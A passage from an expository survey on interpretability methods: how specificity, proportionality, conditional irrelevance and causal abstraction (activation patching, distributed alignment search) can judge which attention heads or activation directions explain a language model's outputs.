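The attention sink in the shared core may act like RNA polymerase, since every task needs it and it does not distinguish one task from another. Every task also needs the core's second head, but that head may act more like DNA. If it copies whichever digits or names the task requires, varying what it copies could change the answer in many ways, as varying DNA changes RNA. It would then have a wide range of influence on every task and still contribute nothing to any task's specificity gap. Zeroing a head cannot show whether it acts like polymerase or like DNA, because zeroing tests only one alternative to the head's normal output.

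Li and Subramani suggest that circuits may overlap because training favours operations that a model can reuse for many tasks, and that this reuse could be part of how models generalise. On this view, overlap is a defect only if tasks ought to have separate circuits. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick had earlier found that IOI and a task about coloured objects share 78% of their attention heads in GPT-2 Medium, and took this as evidence of a shared algorithm. The new results weaken that inference, because even the circuits for addition and science questions overlap heavily. They also do not establish that reuse helps models generalise. A test would need to show whether reuse on one task predicts success on related ones, which Li and Subramani leave open.

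### Heads that match a pattern and heads that matter

Many researchers look for a circuit by first finding heads whose attention follows a pattern that seems useful for the task. The best-known pattern is induction, a form of input selectivity. When a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head attends from the second A to the B and helps the model predict another B.

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tracked induction heads through the training of three models that each use about a billion parameters per token (Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B). Xu counted a head as an induction head if its attention to the induction target was at least 50 times its average attention to other positions. The heads that met this threshold when the circuit first formed overlapped with the final set by only about a third.

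Three heads in OLMoE show how far this ratio can diverge from causal importance:

| Induction ratio during training | What the head attends to at the end | Accuracy lost when Xu zeroed it, points |
|---|---|---|
| Fell from 156 to 1 | The earlier copy of the current token | 3.1 |
| Fell from 59 to 20 | The first token | 0.3 |
| Never above 1 | The earlier copy of the current token | 3.2 |

Disabling the second head did no more damage than disabling random heads from the same layer, but disabling either of the other two clearly did more. Finding the earlier copy of A is a step towards finding what came after it, so a head can help with induction without attending to B. The losses are larger than they look, because the final model gets only 4 to 5% of these artificial sequences right. The evidence is still limited, because OLMoE was the only model in which former induction heads took on this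 other role, and Xu had only one training run of each model.

A head's attention can also match the pattern a task seems to need while the head is useless or harmful for that task. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026), the same three models complete prompts such as "Anna lives in Paris. Boris lives in Rome. Anna lives in". When Xu ablated the five heads in Pythia 1B whose attention best fitted this task, accuracy rose from 49% to 86%. Ablating any one of the five alone raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points. Four of them attended mainly to the first token, and Xu suggests that their usual contribution to the residual stream competes with the computation of the answer.

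The same pattern can also matter more in one model than in another. On IOI, ablating the five heads that most favoured the correct name lowered OLMoE's accuracy by 18 points, compared with 0.5 points for random heads in the same layers. In Pythia 1B, ablating the corresponding heads raised accuracy by 7 points, which is within the normal spread for random heads in that model.

Xu sorts such results into primary causes, secondary causes, correlates, interferers and nulls. An interferer is still a cause on Woodward's account, because removing it changes the outcome. Whether a result is null may also depend on which effect variable is measured. When Xu ablated the OLMoE heads that attend to the wrong name, accuracy barely changed, but the correct name's average lead over the wrong one fell from 3.95 to 0.95 logits.

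Xu's random controls test whether other heads in the same layers would have had the same effect. Like the specificity gap, they approximately test the requirement that an effect have few other causes. They do not test whether the chosen heads also affect other tasks.

### Function vectors and concept vectors

In the OLMoE example, the induction ratio misses heads that do a different part of the same task. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found a wider gap between how heads respond and their causal role. They gave four Llama and Qwen models, with up to 72 billion parameters, examples of seven relations between words, such as antonyms and plurals. Each relation appeared in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice.

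They ranked the attention heads in two ways. For the causal ranking, they scrambled the examples in a prompt so that no relation was left, patched in a head's average activation from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. For the format-invariance ranking, they compared each head's outputs across 1,050 prompts without intervening on the model. A head ranked highly if its outputs were more alike for prompts with the same relation than for prompts with different relations, whatever the format. The sum of the top causal heads' outputs is a function vector, and the sum of the top format-invariant heads' outputs is a concept vector.

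In every model, the two rankings shared none of their top five heads and at most four of their top 20. The function vectors also depended strongly on prompt format. Open-ended and multiple-choice prompts for the same relation produced nearly perpendicular vectors.

Opiełka and colleagues had patched only between prompts of the same format, which might have produced this separation, so they repeated the patching across formats in Llama 3.1 70B. The five heads with the largest effects then included between one and four of the original function heads, and never a concept head. This suggests that the function heads have some stability, meaning that their causal role persists when background conditions change, even though the way they represent the relation changes. The evidence is weak for patching from open-ended into multiple-choice prompts, which raised the correct answer's probability by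 at most 0.02.

The concept heads are not simply inert. In one test, the prompt mixed examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French, and ended with "salty". Llama 3.1 70B gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" only 2%. The researchers then added an antonym vector to the residual stream:

| Format the vector came from | Function vector mainly raised | Concept vector mainly raised |
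|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", by 56 points | "sweet", by 49 points |
| Open-ended French | the starts of French words, by up to 31 points | "sweet", by 54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, by 53 points | "sweet", by 35 points |

The concept vector changed the relation without changing the language or the format, so it was better isolated in this test. But it worked only when the prompt already contained examples of the relation, and the test added the vectors at ten times their natural size. The test shows that later layers can respond to the concept vector, but not that they rely on it in ordinary use.

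Ranking by similarity measures input selectivity, and ranking by patching measures the size of a causal effect. Neither measures specificity in Woodward's sense, because a head could rank first in both and still influence many unrelated behaviours.

### Comparing damage on a target with damage on controls

Some recent work tests for other effects while choosing the components. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, looked for heads that five models use to copy a domain name or an IP address from a record in the prompt. They zeroed each head in turn and measured the drop D in the log-probability of the correct answer. They did the same on three control tasks, and subtracted the average:

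selectivity = D(retrieval) − ⅓ [D(category) + D(abbreviation) + D(arithmetic)]

The category question includes the same record but asks what kind of website it describes. The abbreviation question also includes the record but asks what "IP" stands for. The arithmetic question has no record. This formula holds the cause fixed and compares its effects, so it approximates isolation more directly than the specificity gap does.

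Kadir and colleagues required only that selectivity be positive, which is a lenient test. If removing a head lowers the log-probability by 1 on retrieval, by 1 on the category question and by 0 on the other two controls, the head's selectivity is 0.67. It passes, although it is probably a head for reading records in general. Requiring more damage on the target than on the worst-affected control would exclude it.

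They chose the 20 heads with the strongest patching effects from those that passed, and trained a detector on these heads' outputs to recognise prompts that call for retrieval. The detector was almost perfect on new prompts of the same kinds. But in all five models it also flagged every retrieval question asked without a record, so heads can pass a test of causal selectivity and still respond to the wording of the question.

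A second filter removed heads whose outputs led a simple classifier to flag prompts that merely contained network vocabulary. This left one to nine heads in each model. The false alarm rate on questions without a record fell to zero in the three Qwen models but stayed at 100% in the two Gemma models. Standard accuracy scores were nearly the same with and without this filter, so only the extra control revealed the false alarms.

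Kadir and colleagues also ranked the individual dimensions of the surviving heads' outputs, once by the damage from zeroing each dimension and once by the mutual information between its activations and the type of prompt. The mutual information was computed without any intervention. The two rankings agreed on the top dimension in only one of the five models.

Averaging over control tasks can hide a large effect on one of them. Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, instead measured how a sparse autoencoder feature's effects are spread over six emotions. They zeroed the feature and recorded the change w in the logit of each emotion word. They then turned the absolute changes into shares and computed their entropy:

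pₑ = |wₑ| / Σ|w|

normalised entropy = −Σ pₑ log pₑ / log 6

The result is 0 if the feature affects only one emotion, about 0.39 if it affects two equally, and 1 if it affects all six equally. Entropy here measures how widely the effects of one intervention are spread, whereas range of influence uses it to measure how many outcomes different settings can produce. A low value means good isolation, but only among the six emotions. The shares also don't measure the size of the effect, so Shu and colleagues separately ranked the selective features by causal strength.

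Even after this selection, some features affected more than one emotion. The feature sets for anger and disgust overlapped most, with an average of 0.12 across models. Earlier research on human annotation had found that these two emotions often occur together, so some of the overlap may reflect the emotions themselves rather than a failure to find separate features.

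## Proportionality: how much detail a cause should have

A cause is proportional to its effect if its description includes just enough detail to account for the effect. In the models that Li and Subramani studied, circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks were hardly specific to their tasks, while circuits made of neurons were fairly specific. An explanation therefore depends on how finely the researcher divides the network.

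The standard example comes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red things and nothing else, is shown a scarlet target and pecks. Saying that she pecked because the target was red gives the right amount of detail. "Scarlet" is too specific, since she would also have pecked at a crimson target, and "coloured" is too general, since she would have ignored a blue one.

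*Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* gives Yablo's definition, which compares more and less specific descriptions of the same cause:

- C screens off a more specific description C* if the effect would still have occurred had C occurred without C*.
- C is enough for the effect if it screens off every more specific description.
- C is required by the effect if no more general description screens it off.

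A proportional cause is both enough for its effect and required for it. If an effect depends on an object being red, then being scarlet is not required, because red screens it off, and being coloured is not enough, because it does not screen off red.

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's ‘Variables Problem’*, calls such comparisons vertical. Horizontal comparisons are between causes that can vary independently, such as a wet road and an angry driver. Comparing two attention heads is horizontal, while comparing a head's whole output with one direction within it is vertical, because fixing the output also fixes its value along that direction. Yablo's definition can help a researcher decide how to describe a head, but not which of two heads to include in an explanation.

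### Woodward's two versions

According to the review *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, some philosophers tie proportionality to the truth of causal claims, some to how well the claims explain, and some to when it is appropriate to assert them. Woodward (2018) takes the second view in *Explanatory autonomy*. "The scarlet colour caused the pecking" is true by the interventionist test, since changing the target from scarlet to blue would have stopped Sophie from pecking. Its fault is that it omits the other shades of red that would also have made her peck. A claim can omit more or less, so proportionality comes in degrees.

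In 2010 Woodward set two requirements for a proportional cause. It should convey when each state of the effect would occur, and it should convey nothing else, so different states of the cause should not lead to the same state of the effect. Shapiro and Sober objected to the second requirement with a case in which X = 3 and X = 22 both produce Y = 6. It seems absurd to fault a causal claim because two values of X really do produce the same value of Y.

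The 2018 version drops that requirement. It compares true causal claims about the same effect and, other things being equal, favours the one that more fully represents what the effect depends on. A list of every shade that records whether Sophie pecks at each one now does as well as "red". Woodward accepts this and says that proportionality permits coarse descriptions but doesn't require them.

### Proportionality in bits

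Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, start from the range of influence, I(E; do C), and divide it by three different totals:

specificity of the cause = I(E; do C) / H(E)

specificity of the effect = I(E; do C) / H(do C)

proportionality = I(E; do C) / H(E, do C)

The first measure is the share of the uncertainty about the effect that is removed by setting the cause. The second is the share of the uncertainty about the cause's setting that is removed by seeing the effect. The third equals 1 minus the normalised variation of information, which is Bourrat's measure of one-to-one specificity. Gebharter and Eronen argue that this third measure also captures Woodward's 2010 requirements. The first requirement means that H(E | do C) should be low, and the second that H(do C | E) should be low.

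Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz proposed a related rule in 2017. Gebharter and Eronen describe it as choosing the cause variable that maximises I(E; do C) and minimises H(do C | E). Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, describe the 2017 measure as mutual information alone, which would not penalise superfluous detail.

For example, a head might have eight equally likely activation patterns, of which two make the model write the token "Paris", two "Lyon", two "apple" and two "banana".

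| How the researcher describes the head | H(do C) | Influence in bits | Specificity of the cause | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate patterns | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Four pairs, one for each token | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Four pairs, each mixing two tokens | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Two groups, cities and fruit | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The four-state description that pairs patterns by token is proportional. The eight-state description includes an extra bit that doesn't affect the token, and the two-state description leaves out a bit that does. The third row shows that the researcher has to merge the right states as well as end up with the right number of them.

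The right level of detail depends on the effect being explained. If the researcher records only whether the model names a city or a fruit, the two-state description has a proportionality of 1, the four pairs sorted by token fall to 0.5, and the eight patterns fall to 0.33. A researcher should therefore choose the output before choosing the level of detail.

Unlike range of influence, proportionality also limits the size of a group of components. In the earlier example of a model that writes "yes" when exactly one of two heads is active, each head alone has 0 bits of influence and so a proportionality of 0. The pair has 1 bit of influence and 2 bits of entropy, so its proportionality is 0.5. Adding a third head that does nothing lowers this to 0.33, while describing the pair only by whether exactly one head is active raises it to 1. The entire final vector is likewise a poor explanation of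 a single word because, although it controls the word completely, nearly all its detail is irrelevant.

### Higher-level causes have no extra control

Philosophers often use proportionality to defend explanations that cite minds or markets against explanations that cite neurons or atoms. Gebharter and Eronen tested this defence on a model in which each lower-level state determines a higher-level state, but several lower-level states can realise the same higher-level one. The same relation holds between an attention head's exact activation and the name it carries.

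A higher-level cause can be more proportional than the states that realise it, but never more specific. All its influence passes through those states, so a researcher who knows which of them occurred knows at least as much about the effect as one who knows only the higher-level cause.

A higher-level cause can be more proportional than a lower-level one even when it leaves out relevant detail. In one example, four lower-level states are equally common. Two of them realise the higher-level state a₁ and lead to an effect with probabilities of 50% and 80%. The other two realise a₂, and each leads to that effect with a probability of 20%.

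| Description of the cause | Influence in bits | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| Four lower-level states | 0.192 | 0.069 |
| Two higher-level states | 0.156 | 0.085 |

Merging the states removes about a fifth of the control but half of the cause's entropy, so proportionality rises. A researcher who maximised proportionality would therefore merge the states and lose the difference between 50% and 80%.

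If all the lower-level states that realise a higher-level state have the same effect, merging them loses no information about the effect, and the higher-level cause is at least as proportional as the lower-level one. Gebharter and Eronen doubt that this condition is often met, since it fails even if two realisers give the effect probabilities of 70% and 69%. It will rarely hold exactly in a transformer, because two activations almost always give slightly different logits.

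### Causal emergence

Merging states can also appear to increase control. For example, a feature might have eight activation levels, with the model answering in English at seven of them and in French at the eighth. If the experimenter uses all eight levels equally often, the feature has 0.54 bits of control over the language. If the experimenter merges the seven English levels into one state and uses the two remaining states equally often, it has 1 bit.

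Erik Hoel's theory of causal emergence treats such a gain as a sign that the higher-level description is causally stronger than the detailed one. The theory uses effective information, which gives every possible cause equal weight (*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, 2023).

Critics attribute the gain to this choice of weights. The experimenter selects the French level one time in eight in the detailed description, but half the time in the merged one. If the experimenter keeps the original frequencies, the merged states have weights of 7/8 and 1/8, and the control is 0.54 bits again. The detailed description can also reach 1 bit if the experimenter uses the French level half the time and divides the other half among the remaining seven levels. Gebharter and Eronen similarly show that no merging can add control when the frequencies of the lower-level states are held fixed.

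Equal weights are arguably the natural design for an experimenter who can set only the merged variable. The extra 0.46 bits then come from a better choice of experiments, which anybody who can set all eight levels could also make.

The effect is not peculiar to effective information. Comolatti and Hoel found it under other measures too, in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022). Some of these measures also correct for the number of states, which gives merging a second advantage. *Engineering Emergence* (2025) uses the score

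CP = determinism + specificity − 1

where specificity means 1 minus degeneracy. Determinism is high when each cause reliably leads to one effect, and degeneracy is high when many causes lead to the same effect. On the usual definitions, which scale both by the logarithm of the number of states n, the score equals I(E; do C) / log₂ n.

Suppose a system has eight states. Each of the first seven leads at random to any of those seven, and the eighth always leads to itself. If all eight are equally likely, the influence is 0.54 bits and the score is 0.54 / 3, or 0.18. Merging the first seven without changing the frequencies raises the score to 0.54, because the divisor for two states is 1. Giving the two merged states equal weight then raises it to 1. Only this second increase depends on changing the interventions. The first comes from describing the system more economically, which is close to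 what proportionality measures.

### Franklin-Hall's objection

The measures so far assume that the candidate descriptions cover the same possibilities. Franklin-Hall argues that without this assumption, Woodward's 2010 version of proportionality cannot pick the right level of detail. For example, a variable might have only two values, scarlet and cyan. Sophie pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so the values of the cause match those of the effect one to one. By Woodward's standard, scarlet/cyan is as good as red/not-red, and the formula for proportionality also gives it a perfect 1.

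Activation patching often uses variables of this kind. An experimenter who patches in one activation from a "Paris" prompt and one from a "Rome" prompt may find that each reliably produces its own city. The result is perfectly proportional over those two activations, but it does not show which of their features mattered or which other activations would have had the same effect.

Franklin-Hall argues that an obvious repair, requiring the cause variable to cover every way the effect could come about, goes too far. Sophie might also peck if somebody gave her food, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum. The best explanation of her pecking would then be that she saw red or received food or was tickled or was stimulated. This gives little idea of what actually happened, a condition Franklin-Hall calls "explanatory hypoxia".

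Woodward answers the first half of the objection with the 2018 version of proportionality. On that version, red/not-red is better than scarlet/cyan because it also covers what Sophie does when she sees crimson or green.

Colour and tickling are distinct variables because an experimenter can set each without setting the other. A blindfold would block the effect of the colour but not the effect of the tickling, and a causal model that lumps the two into one variable cannot represent this difference. Similarly, if two heads can each make a network write "Paris", an experimenter can ablate one and leave the other alone. A description that mentions both heads separately is therefore better than "at least one of the heads carries Paris".

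This reply does not cover every case of excessive generality. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* discusses the claim that Socrates died because he drank poison, which is more general than the claim that he died because he drank hemlock but does not seem like a better explanation. Hemlock and other poisons can be values of a single variable, so the test for distinct variables does not exclude the more general claim.

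*Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* gives another reason to prefer red/not-red to scarlet/cyan. It builds on causal feature learning, a method from machine learning that puts two states in the same group exactly when they have the same effect:

x₁ ~ x₂ if and only if P(Y=y | do(x₁)) = P(Y=y | do(x₂)) for every y

This gives the coarsest grouping in which intervening to produce any member of a group has the same effect. For the space of all colours, the groups are red and not-red. Causal feature learning compares only finer and coarser groupings of one space, but scarlet/cyan leaves most colours out, so the article extends the comparison to variables that cover different ranges. On this account, red/not-red is better because the claim about it is strictly more informative. If Sophie pecks at red and nothing else, then she pecks at scarlet and not at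 cyan, but the reverse does not follow.

A researcher could apply the grouping rule to saved activations from a head, but the result might explain very little. For example, "The head was in one of the states that make the model write 'Paris'" is perfectly proportional but almost uninformative. The grouping becomes informative if the researcher can recognise the activations in it without running the rest of the model, for instance because they all point in a similar direction.

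### Conditional irrelevance

Woodward accepts that a coarse description need not beat a detailed one, and asks instead when it loses nothing. The answer is conditional irrelevance. Detailed variables are irrelevant to an effect, conditional on coarser ones, if three things hold:

1. Some intervention on the coarse variables changes the effect.
2. Some intervention on the detailed variables changes the effect.
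3. Once an intervention has fixed the coarse variables, no further change in the detailed ones that is compatible with those values makes any difference to the effect.

A target's exact shade is irrelevant to whether Sophie pecks, given that the target is red. Almost all differences in the positions and speeds of a gas's molecules are likewise irrelevant to its pressure, given its temperature and other large-scale properties. Woodward quotes the physicists Goldenfeld and Kadanoff, who point out that without this kind of irrelevance, engineers would have to model a bulldozer's quarks.

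In bits, the third condition says that the detailed variable has no influence left once the coarse one is fixed:

I(E; do C_detailed | do C_coarse) = 0

For the head with eight patterns and four tokens, the leftover influence is 0 bits if the researcher pairs the patterns by token and 1 bit if they group them into cities and fruit.

Conditional irrelevance is easy to test in a transformer. If a head seems to carry a name, the experimenter can save its output on many prompts about Anna, paste these outputs one at a time into the same new prompt, and see whether the model's probabilities change. If they do, the head's exact activation matters beyond the name it carries. The experimenter should repeat the test for every name, because conditional irrelevance has to hold for all values of the coarse variable (here, the name). It therefore requires more than that several activations can carry the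 same name.

Perfect irrelevance is rare, so Woodward also allows approximate irrelevance, in which the details matter only for exceptional values or outside a certain range. Omitting the details then loses some information, and someone has to decide whether the loss is small enough.

Gebharter and Eronen object that proportionality no longer adds anything to specificity in Woodward's 2018 account. The account requires only that a cause be as informative as possible about its effect, which specificity already measures. A coarse description can be as informative as a detailed one, but never more so. This seems right, so any preference for the coarse description needs another justification.

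Woodward's practical answer for most sciences is that the criteria apply only to explanations somebody can produce, and nobody can derive stock prices from particle physics. This restriction helps less with transformers, because researchers have every weight and can compute the effect of any intervention exactly. Woodward also says that a derivation can count as produced even if people cannot follow it. The full computation of a language model may therefore qualify as an explanation of its output, even though no reader could use it.

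### Compression and acceptable loss

A coarse description is shorter, which is a reason to prefer it if it loses little information. In *Evaluations of Causal Claims Reflect a Trade-Off Between Informativeness and Compression*, Kinney and Lombrozo treat proportionality and stability as two forms of this trade-off. A proportional description merges states of the cause without losing much information about the effect. A causal relation is stable if one can leave out the background conditions without losing much information.

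They measure the loss in moving from a detailed cause X to a compressed one X′ as

L = Σ_x q(do x) Σ_y p(y) log₂ [p(y) / p(y | do x)] − Σ_x′ q(do x′) Σ_y p(y) log₂ [p(y) / p(y | do x′)]

where q gives the probabilities of the interventions. Each half measures how far the interventions move the effect from its overall distribution. It resembles mutual information with the two distributions swapped, and it becomes infinite if an intervention makes some outcome impossible. For language models, the difference in ordinary mutual information is probably safer, because the loss in Kinney and Lombrozo's formula can depend heavily on outcomes that an intervention makes very unlikely.

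The earlier head that carries the instruction "write the first name mentioned" or "write the second" is an extreme case of instability. Its effect reverses when the order of the names changes, so a claim that leaves out the order captures none of the head's one bit of control.

Kinney and Lombrozo tested whether people judge causal claims this way. They told 450 participants about an imaginary mushroom that often grows bumpy stems in high-mineral soil. In that soil, 70% of the mushrooms had bumpy stems when sodium was low, and 70%, 85% or 98% did when sodium was high, depending on the participant's group. In low-mineral soil, the rate was always 1%. Other participants read that the difference came from watering with salty or fresh water, which made it a background condition. Parallel versions described an insect and a rock.

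The participants then rated how good it would be to include each claim in a summary. The short claim mentioned only the minerals, and the detailed claim also mentioned the high sodium or the salty water.

| Bumpy stems with high sodium or salty water | Loss L | Claim with the higher average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | Short |
| 85% | 0.03 | No significant difference |
| 98% | 0.31 | Detailed |

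Whether the short claim merged two kinds of soil or left out the water made no detectable difference. In a second experiment, 483 participants rated the short claim separately from the detailed ones. They again favoured the short claim when the loss was zero, but already favoured the detailed one at a loss of 0.07. The results support a common account of proportionality and stability in people's judgments, but do not establish how much loss a good explanation may have.

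Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, turn the trade-off into a search problem. Given a detailed variable X, they look for a compressed variable T that minimises

I(X; T) − β I(Y; do T)

The first term is the amount of detail T keeps, and the second is T's control over the effect Y. The number β sets how many bits of detail one bit of control is worth.

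For the head with eight patterns, the eight-state description scores 3 − 2β, the four-state one 2 − 2β, the two-state one 1 − β, and no description 0. Lower scores are better, so the four-state description is always better than the eight-state one, and it is better than the other two options whenever β is more than 1. In Gebharter and Eronen's example with probabilities of 50% and 80%, keeping all four states adds 1 bit of detail and about 0.037 bits of control, so it is better than merging them only if β is above about 27.

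Many values of X may correspond to one value of T, so the method also needs a rule for setting T. Simoes and colleagues average over those values and, in practice, start from equal probabilities for all values of X. For a head that carries names, "set the name to Anna" would mean using each saved Anna activation in turn. The choice of interventions therefore affects the compressed description too.

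No formula determines β. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* gives the example of a cigarette brand that causes slightly more lung cancer than the others. A variable that distinguishes the brands is more informative, but it is no use to someone who only wants to avoid cancer, because the advice is not to smoke at all. Kinney and Lombrozo conclude that the acceptable loss may depend on what a person wants to do. Woodward, who wants proportionality to be independent of individual interests, replies that it is an ideal that holds other things being equal.

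The same disagreement arises for a head whose activations make the model write "Paris" with probabilities between 0.88 and 0.92. A researcher who wants to know how the model chooses the city can merge these activations into one state, but one who studies whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy may need to keep them separate.

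## Causal abstraction as a test of proportionality

Interpretability researchers who want to merge a network's activations into a few meaningful states usually test their proposals with causal abstraction. They write a small high-level model, such as an algorithm with two or three variables, and match each variable to part of the network. Then they check whether interventions on the small model have the same results as the matching interventions on the network. This tests several variables at once, and how they combine.

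### Swapping a partial sum

The Stanford AI Lab explains the method with a network that correctly adds three numbers and has three hidden neurons, L1, L2 and L3. A researcher suspects that the network adds the first two numbers, keeps the third separately, and then combines the results:

S1 = x + y

w = z

S2 = S1 + w

Suppose the researcher thinks that L3 carries S1. The test has five steps:

1. Run the high-level model on [1, 3, 5]. S1 is 4 and the output is 9.
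2. Run it on [4, 5, 6]. S1 is 9 and the output is 15.
3. Run it on the first input again, but set S1 to 9. The output is now 9 + 5 = 14, which is the prediction.
4. Run the network on both inputs, and paste L3's value from the second run into the first.
5. Compare the network's output with 14.

This is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a prediction attached. An output of 9 would mean that the swap had no effect, and 15 would suggest that L3 carries the whole sum. An output of 14 supports the hypothesis, but only weakly, because L3 might have added 5 for some other reason. The researcher therefore repeats the swap with many pairs of inputs and computes the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

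IIA = swaps after which the two outputs match / all swaps

If few outputs are possible, a useless alignment can have a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) by chance, about 50% on a task where "true" and "false" answers are equally common. A network can also answer every question correctly but have a low IIA because it computes the answers differently from the high-level causal model.

The full definition of causal abstraction is stricter. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give each high-level variable its own set of low-level variables and a function that translates their values. The high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network if, for every input and every intervention i that has a translation,

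translation of (the network's state after i) = the high-level model's state after (the translation of i)

Many low-level values can translate to the same high-level value. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) calls such a set of low-level values a fiber. IIA checks only the final output, and only for activations that real inputs produce.

### Learning the directions

Single neurons rarely correspond to the variables of an algorithm. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a two-neuron network that computes "and", which means it outputs "true" only if both inputs are true. The network rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron's value mixes both. For the input (false, true), the neurons' values are −0.34 and 0.94. The network adds the two values, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is positive.

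If the first neuron carried the first input, pasting in its value from (true, true) would change the answer to "true". That value is 0.60, and 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer stays "false". Rotating the axes back by 20 degrees gives two coordinates that equal the two inputs, and swapping the first coordinate changes the answer to "true", as predicted.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation like this one:

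1. The researcher chooses a high-level model, a layer, and the number of directions for each variable.
2. DAS rotates the layer's activations for two inputs, replaces the chosen coordinates of one with those of the other, and rotates the result back.
3. The rest of the network runs on the altered activations.
4. DAS measures the mismatch between the network's output and the high-level prediction, and adjusts the rotation to reduce it. The network's own weights stay fixed.

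*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version, Boundless DAS, which also learns how many directions each variable needs. Grant and colleagues describe the activity in the directions that no variable uses as functionally irrelevant, but swapping only the used directions does not test this.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that takes two pairs of objects and should output "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Their main high-level model computes whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS reached an IIA of 100%, while the best alignment of groups of whole neurons reached 73%. In the third layer, DAS did no better than chance.

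### Which details the test can drop

A coarse variable passes the test only if the details it omits make no difference to the output. The adding network allows a direct test of this condition, which Woodward calls conditional irrelevance. The inputs [1, 3, 5] and [2, 2, 6] have the same S1, so swapping L3 between them should leave each output unchanged.

If the inputs are random digits, the first two digits have 6.64 bits of entropy and their sum has 4.03. With the third digit fixed, the sum determines the output. The sum has a proportionality of 4.03 / 4.03, or 1, and the pair of digits has a proportionality of 4.03 / 6.64, or 0.61. Describing the network by the sum instead of the pair removes 2.6 bits that have no effect on the output.

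However, the hypothesis that L3 carries both digits separately would have the same IIA as the hypothesis that it carries their sum, because both make the same prediction for every swap. Geiger and colleagues therefore look for finer variables inside the directions that DAS finds. In the equality network, they found no sign that the directions for "the left pair matches" also carried the identity of the first object, since the IIA for that identity was about 51%.

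They found the opposite in BERT, an early language model, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found 256 directions in layer 9 that seemed to carry the relation between the two words, with an IIA of 100%. But these directions could be split almost perfectly into one part for each word. The relation is the right amount of detail for explaining the answer, but layer 9 still stores the words themselves.

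A model can also be too coarse and still pass the test. A model of the adding network could track only whether S1 and w are odd or even, and predict only whether the total is odd or even. It would pass whenever the full model does. With the third digit fixed, the parity of S1 has a proportionality of 1 for the parity of the total, but only 0.25 for the total itself. Even a model with no intermediate variables passes whenever the network gives the right answers.

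The same problem arose in practice with the equality network. Geiger and colleagues tested a second high-level model that includes the left equality as a variable but computes the rest of the answer in one step. In a network with 32 neurons per layer, this model and the model with both equalities each reached an IIA of 99%. Both therefore pass the causal abstraction test, which gives no reason to prefer one.

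### Matching any algorithm to any network

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example of what translations more flexible than rotations allow, using a circuit that solves the equality task with two variables. D1 records whether the left pair matches, and D2 records the final answer, which the circuit computes directly from all four objects. The circuit never computes whether the right pair matches, but the right pair matches exactly when D1 and D2 are equal. A translation can therefore define "the right pair matches" as a variable, and the circuit then counts as implementing the algorithm with both equalities. However, to change the left equality without changing the right one, a researcher has to set D1 and also rewrite the rule for D2.

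Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with unrestricted translations, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- In every layer, some activation can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
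- The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions matter most. If the input can be recovered exactly from an activation, a complicated enough translation can compute whatever the algorithm would have computed from that input. After a swap, the translation can supply an activation that produces the answer the algorithm predicts, so the translation performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

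Sutter and colleagues tested this with three kinds of translation: none, so that variables had to match groups of neurons; rotations, as in DAS; and a trainable non-linear network that can run in reverse. On the equality task, rotations worked worse in later layers, as Geiger and colleagues had found. Non-linear translations worked almost perfectly in every layer, so their results no longer gave evidence of where the network computes the equalities.

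They also used the indirect object identification task, with a high-level variable that recorded whether the names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. Non-linear translations achieved a perfect IIA in Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the task. For the largest model, with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer translation worked almost perfectly throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Rotations came close to a perfect IIA only in the fully trained model.

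The theorem does not guarantee that training will find a suitable translation. No translation scored much above 50% for an algorithm that copies the first object before comparing anything, even though the activations seemed to contain the object's identity. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their non-linear network.

Restricting translations to linear ones is safer but does not solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear translation can join two unrelated directions. One direction distinguishes the inputs, for example by the gender of a sentence's subject. The other changes the output, for example from "is" to "are". When these are joined, swapping a man for a woman makes the model write a plural verb, as though it had a rule that women take plural verbs.

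They found such a translation in Pythia-1B, consisting of a rotation followed by an adjustable linear map on just two of the rotated coordinates. Rotations alone had a weaker effect, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that rotations can also create these parasite features under stricter conditions.

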